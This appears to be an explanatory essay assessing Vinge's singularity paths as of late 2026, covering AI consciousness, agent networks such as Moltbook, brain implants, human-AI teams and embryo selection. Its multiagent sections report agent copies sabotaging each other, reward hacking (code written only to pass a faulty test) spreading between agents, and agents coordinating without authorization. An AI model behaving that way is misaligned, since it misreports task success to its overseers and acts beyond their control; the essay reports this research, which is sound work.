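Vinge's first path was the development of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. If "awake" means conscious, the growth in computers' abilities hasn't settled whether they are awake. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious or soon will be, and that companies will have made thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed before anyone knows.

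He points out that experts disagree widely. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious, and in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 percent. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the linguist Emily Bender are among those who think conscious AI is very far off, if it is possible at all. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 percent expected it within ten years and 70 percent by 2100.

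Asking the models doesn't help much, because they learned language from people who often describe their feelings. A model with no experiences could easily produce the same sentences.

AI companies also disagree about machine consciousness. In *Exploring model welfare* (2025), Anthropic announced a research programme on whether its models' welfare might matter, but acknowledged there was no scientific consensus on whether they could be conscious. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, published the same year, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that current models showed no evidence of consciousness and that companies should avoid building models that seem conscious. The dispute affects how people ought to treat these systems, but developers didn't need to resolve it to make them more capable.

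### Networks of agents

For a few days in early 2026, a network seemed to have woken up. Moltbook, a forum open only to AI agents, launched on January 28, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Posts on the site included debates about machine consciousness, a new religion about crustaceans and declarations that humanity was obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's homepage later listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

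Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated how much of this the agents had done by themselves. Their software activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should have posted regularly. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time between them. A result below 0.5 suggested an agent running on its own, and one above 1 suggested a person prompting it at irregular times. By this measure, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were under human influence and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Security researchers had also found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time.

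Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved, and signs of human influence in the posts' content didn't match the timing. But a 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 percent had irregular rhythms, as one would expect if people were prompting them.

On their own, the agents interacted in a rather shallow way. Nearly 94 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may have been "a thin simulacrum of human online behavior", or that social behaviour among agents, if it exists, may not resemble ours. Moltbook included its human users, as Vinge's network path requires, but many of them took part by controlling agents.

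Researchers at Google DeepMind still take the possibility of a capable network seriously. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that has general intelligence although none of its members does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any task people routinely do.) In the paper's example of a financial report, one agent hands out the work, a second searches for filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. A network would become a patchwork AGI when it could routinely solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

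They suggest that this could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better way of assigning tasks. Such a method would be a good candidate for Bostrom's missing ingredient. People could be part of the system, which would still count in a weaker sense if it set the goals and hired them only for narrow jobs. Vinge had a much larger role in mind for a network's "associated users."

This is a hypothesis about future networks, and current ones often fail at basic tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes multiagent systems as "still in their infancy". In one experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make. All four agents knew the facts that pointed to the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were split among them, each known to only one agent. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose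 correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups of the other models 17 to 36 percent, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Anthropic also assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies began sabotaging each other's work, although many later agreed to a truce. Identical copies evidently don't act as a single agent when their instructions conflict.

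Cooperating agents did better when the work was easy to divide. Forty-five agents sharing a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. The two methods were about equally efficient in the code they both covered.

### How behaviour spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. They cheated if they wrote code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

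In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one persistent cheater in each network. Every agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had passed. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating ended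 at 12 percent. No agents cheated on a second problem.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time it saw one. The tasks were also all of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, a habit can spread through a network without central direction. That doesn't give the network a purpose of its own, since each agent was only trying to get its own code accepted. Joint action is closer to what Vinge meant, and in August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents had coordinated in ways nobody had authorized.

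### The four tests applied

| Test | The internet and its users | A trained model | A network of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became a mind without anyone designing it as one | No; undesigned, but not a mind | No; developers built it deliberately | Not yet; people design the agents, but a group could gain abilities nobody planned |
| Spread across the network | Yes | No; it runs in data centres | Often |
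| Acts as one agent | No | Yes, when it has a task and tools | Sometimes, for a set task |
| Superhuman across a wide range | Not as a single mind | In mathematics, but uneven elsewhere | Not reliably beyond its best members |

A network of agents comes closest to Vinge's second path, but it is made of machines from his first. Evans and colleagues doubt that it will ever become one mind. They expect billions of people and even more agents to form an intelligence that grows "like a city". Its agents would split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine. This is close to what Vinge described in 1996, when he imagined large minds that form for a task and then break up. A city can be more intelligent than any of its residents without acting as one agent, so such a network might never pass the third test, however capable it became.

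Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognize a patchwork AGI if one emerged. They propose watching for groups of agents with dense, lasting connections and tracking the hardest problems those groups can solve.

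## What became of the two paths that improve human minds?

By December 2026, brain implants had restored speech to a few paralysed people, and parents could pay to rank embryos by predicted IQ. Neither technology had made anyone superhumanly intelligent. People achieved far more with computers outside their heads, but in the most impressive cases the computer did the part beyond human ability.

### Brain-computer interfaces

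In 1993, Vinge thought a slow link into the brain might work even if the electrodes missed their exact targets, because people could learn to use whatever connection they had. "Even 100 bits per second" would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand times as much. Engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system to build it, and to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast connection alongside the existing senses, rather than taking one over, would be harder still. He suggested the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

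His figure for the optic nerve was reasonable. *The restless brain* puts the retina's output at about a million bits per second, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of ten million, scaled up from guinea pig recordings. But anyone with healthy eyes already receives that much information. A link of this kind could restore sight or replace a screen, but it is hard to see why it would make a sighted person more intelligent.

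The best results so far come from devices that carry information out of the brain. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he intends, and a language model turns the estimates into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute.

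He rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself. The accuracy of over 99 percent given in the paper's abstract comes from a slower test, in which he read sentences aloud from a screen at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5 percent accuracy.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced a faster result in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong. The company didn't say what kind of task the participant was doing. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation.

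Other implants decode attempted hand movements. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had people type by attempting to move their fingers. One man started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110. A second participant, with a third as many electrodes, reached 47, according to Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the decoder's design stayed the same while the faster typist improved, which supports Vinge's faith in human learning.

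To compare these speeds with Vinge's figures, we can convert them to bits per second. Sixty words a minute is one word a second, or about six characters, counting the space after the word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the rate is about 6 bits per second, or 5 to 8 given the uncertainty in both averages.

| Use of the implant | People | Speed | Errors | Approximate bits per second |
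|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at home (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 words a minute | 8% of sentences rated incorrect | 5.6 |
| Speech (Neuralink) | 1 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% of words | 7.5 |
| Typing (Jude and colleagues) | 2 | 110 characters a minute for the faster | 1.6% | 1.8 |

On this measure, 100 bits per second would be about 1,000 words a minute, far more than any patient needs for conversation. Vinge may have been counting eight bits per character, the way computers store text. In that case his figure comes to about 125 words a minute, and Neuralink's participant has reached more than half that speed.

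Paradromics claims to have passed 100 bits per second already. Its *Think Fast* reports that the company's implant exceeded 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark. Paradromics ran that test before its first long-term human implant in June 2026. The test measures how much the device can transmit, which may be much more than a person has to say. In September, the company announced that its first participant had used the implant to talk with her grandchildren by telephone, but didn't give a speed.

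Computer chips implanted in the brain remain experimental devices for people with severe disabilities. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial in November 2026. A pivotal trial is the large study that normally comes before an application to sell a device. The company had by then worked with more than 30 participants.

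### Would a faster connection make anyone smarter?

Musk wants implants to solve what he calls a "bandwidth problem", in which quick minds have to communicate through slow mouths and fingers. But the mouth and fingers may not be the cause of the slowness. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

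The estimate counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task. How hard a typist presses a key doesn't count, since the text comes out the same. Someone typing 100 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second, worth about one bit each, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Very different activities give similar results. For a memory champion who recited 1,467 numbers, the estimate was 4.9 bits per second (The New York Times, 2024).

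If people form their choices at this speed, a faster connection between brain and computer will be idle most of the time. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that extra electrodes can reduce errors and shorten the delay between intention and action, but with diminishing returns, because the next intention takes just as long to form. He repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through an advanced Neuralink might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. According to Scientific American, they call the feeling that our thoughts are much richer and faster than this "the Musk illusion".

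Neuralink's cursor results fit the estimate fairly well. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse. Antipov's *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant reached 11.32, so bypassing the hand was slightly faster than using it. But current implants record from only a small sample of neurons, which may also limit users' speed.

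The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei questioned in The New York Times whether the estimate captured the full flow of information. Paradromics, which has an interest in the answer, puts the coordination of the body's joints at 465 bits per second. Speech may also carry more information than the calculation above implies. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a measurement of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

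Another possible objection is that slow fingers limit typing speed. Meister replied in The Transmitter that people also take in information through the early stages of perception at about 10 bits per second, without using their fingers. A faster stream of thought could still exist without reaching behaviour, and Jiang treats its size as an open question.

The higher figures give little support to Vinge's path. Balancing and reaching use a great deal of information, but sending all of it to a computer would not make a person better at physics. Speech, at 39 bits per second, is still more than 25,000 times slower than Vinge's optic link. An interface would probably have to do some of its users' thinking to make them superhuman, and a computer can do that without surgery.

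### Teams of people and computers

Vinge claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Entering computers on their own had helped AI research, and he thought entering teams might help IA in the same way.

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in which each player used a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the machines seem to have cancelled his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master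 and the Computer* (2010) that a good method of working together could matter more than the strength of either partner.

The advantage disappeared as chess programs improved. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled a leading program was more likely to worsen its move than to improve it. The international correspondence chess federation still lets players consult engines, and nearly all games between the best correspondence players end in draws.

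Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was stronger. They did better than the stronger partner when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. They did badly on decisions and better on creative tasks such as writing, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

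The losses make sense because overruling an AI helps only if the user is right more often than the AI in those cases, and a weaker partner will find them hard to recognize. Goh and colleagues found an example in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult cases, and doctors without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

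Results for ordinary office work are more encouraging. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, and individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. AI amplified human ability, though not to a superhuman level. All these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. As models improve, they outperform people in more kinds of work, and the pooled results showed losses where the AI was better than the person.

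### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous case is also the hardest to classify. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

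Alpöge guided the approach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

There is a good case for calling this IA. A skilled person chose a direction, used a computer to go much further than anyone could alone, and solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. Vinge's proposals included programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving them information, as this one certainly did.

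But IA was supposed to raise human ability rather than build a separate mind, and Claude is separate. It works for millions of other people, and by Alpöge's account it was well ahead when the proof was finished. No one could follow the whole argument in its original form. Reading it at one line a second would take 197 days without sleep. A later version of 76,000 lines would take about 21 hours, if the reader could understand Lean at that speed.

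Nobody has reported testing whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge, or with a less able mathematician. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, released twelve days later, suggests that it might have, because an internal model found that argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. The Riemann proof is probably best described as the work of a human-AI team in which the superhuman part came from the AI. Human-computer chess teams went through the same stage, until human help no longer improved the programs' play.

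### Choosing and editing embryos

Vinge's biological path has moved more slowly, and its main technique today is embryo selection. During IVF, a clinic usually creates several embryos, and it can take a few cells from each so that a laboratory can read their DNA. For each genetic variant, a computer multiplies the number of copies an embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) by the variant's estimated effect on a trait, then adds up the results to get a polygenic score. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

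The greatest possible gain in IQ is easy to estimate:

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. Suppose that additive genetic effects, meaning those that simply add up, account for half of it, or 112.5.
2. About half of that genetic variance occurs between siblings. This leaves 56.25, and its square root gives a spread of 7.5 points.
3. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
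4. A perfect score would therefore gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) gave this figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* and showed that the returns diminish quickly, with a choice from 100 embryos gaining only about 19 points. Real scores are much less accurate. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated that the technology of the time would gain about 2.5 points on average. They also looked at large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

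Scores have improved since then, and companies now sell them. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 for tests that included predicted IQ, and that Herasight charged up to $50,000. Shai Carmi, a statistical geneticist who worked on the 2019 study, told the newspaper that current models explained 5 to 10 percent of the differences in cognitive ability between people, and that parents who used them might gain three or four IQ points.

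None of this comes near superhuman intelligence. Even the ideal gain of 11.5 points would move an average child only to about the 78th percentile. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over several generations of embryos in the laboratory, and put the maximum gain from five rounds at about 65 points. That would require making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which scientists have done in mice.

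The other proposal is to edit embryos directly. Visscher and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of some common diseases, if those variants actually cause them. Intelligence is a much harder target because it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and every edit risks unintended damage. The start-up Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, had raised about $30 million by late 2025 for research on embryo editing. The company says it aims to prevent disease. In May 2025, three organizations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies.

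The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that clinics shouldn't yet offer polygenic screening of embryos. Polygenic scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies are of Europeans. Some genetic variants also affect several traits, and the geneticist Sasha Gusev warned that parents who choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ could unknowingly choose a higher chance of autism.

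Even a much better technique would be slow, because an embryo chosen in December 2026 will become an adult in about 2045. Parents would have had to choose an embryo by about 2011 to produce an adult who was working by 2030, the end of Vinge's window, and useful genetic scores for intelligence did not exist then.

### Is it safer to amplify people?

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be a safer path because it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendance", but he concluded only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers warned that it could create a "sinister elite". Vinge also thought that much of our evolved aggression might be unnecessary in today's world, where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises.

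Today's AI isn't quite the mind built from scratch that Vinge thought might be kinder. Language models don't share our evolutionary history, but they learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about rivalry and deceit.

So far, neither brain implants nor embryo selection has produced the elite his reviewer feared. Implants have gone to severely disabled people, and the three or four IQ points that embryo selection offers for $50,000 are too few to create a ruling class. Unequal access to AI is a more immediate concern. For example, the model that settled the invariant subspace problem was available to Anthropic's staff but not to the public.
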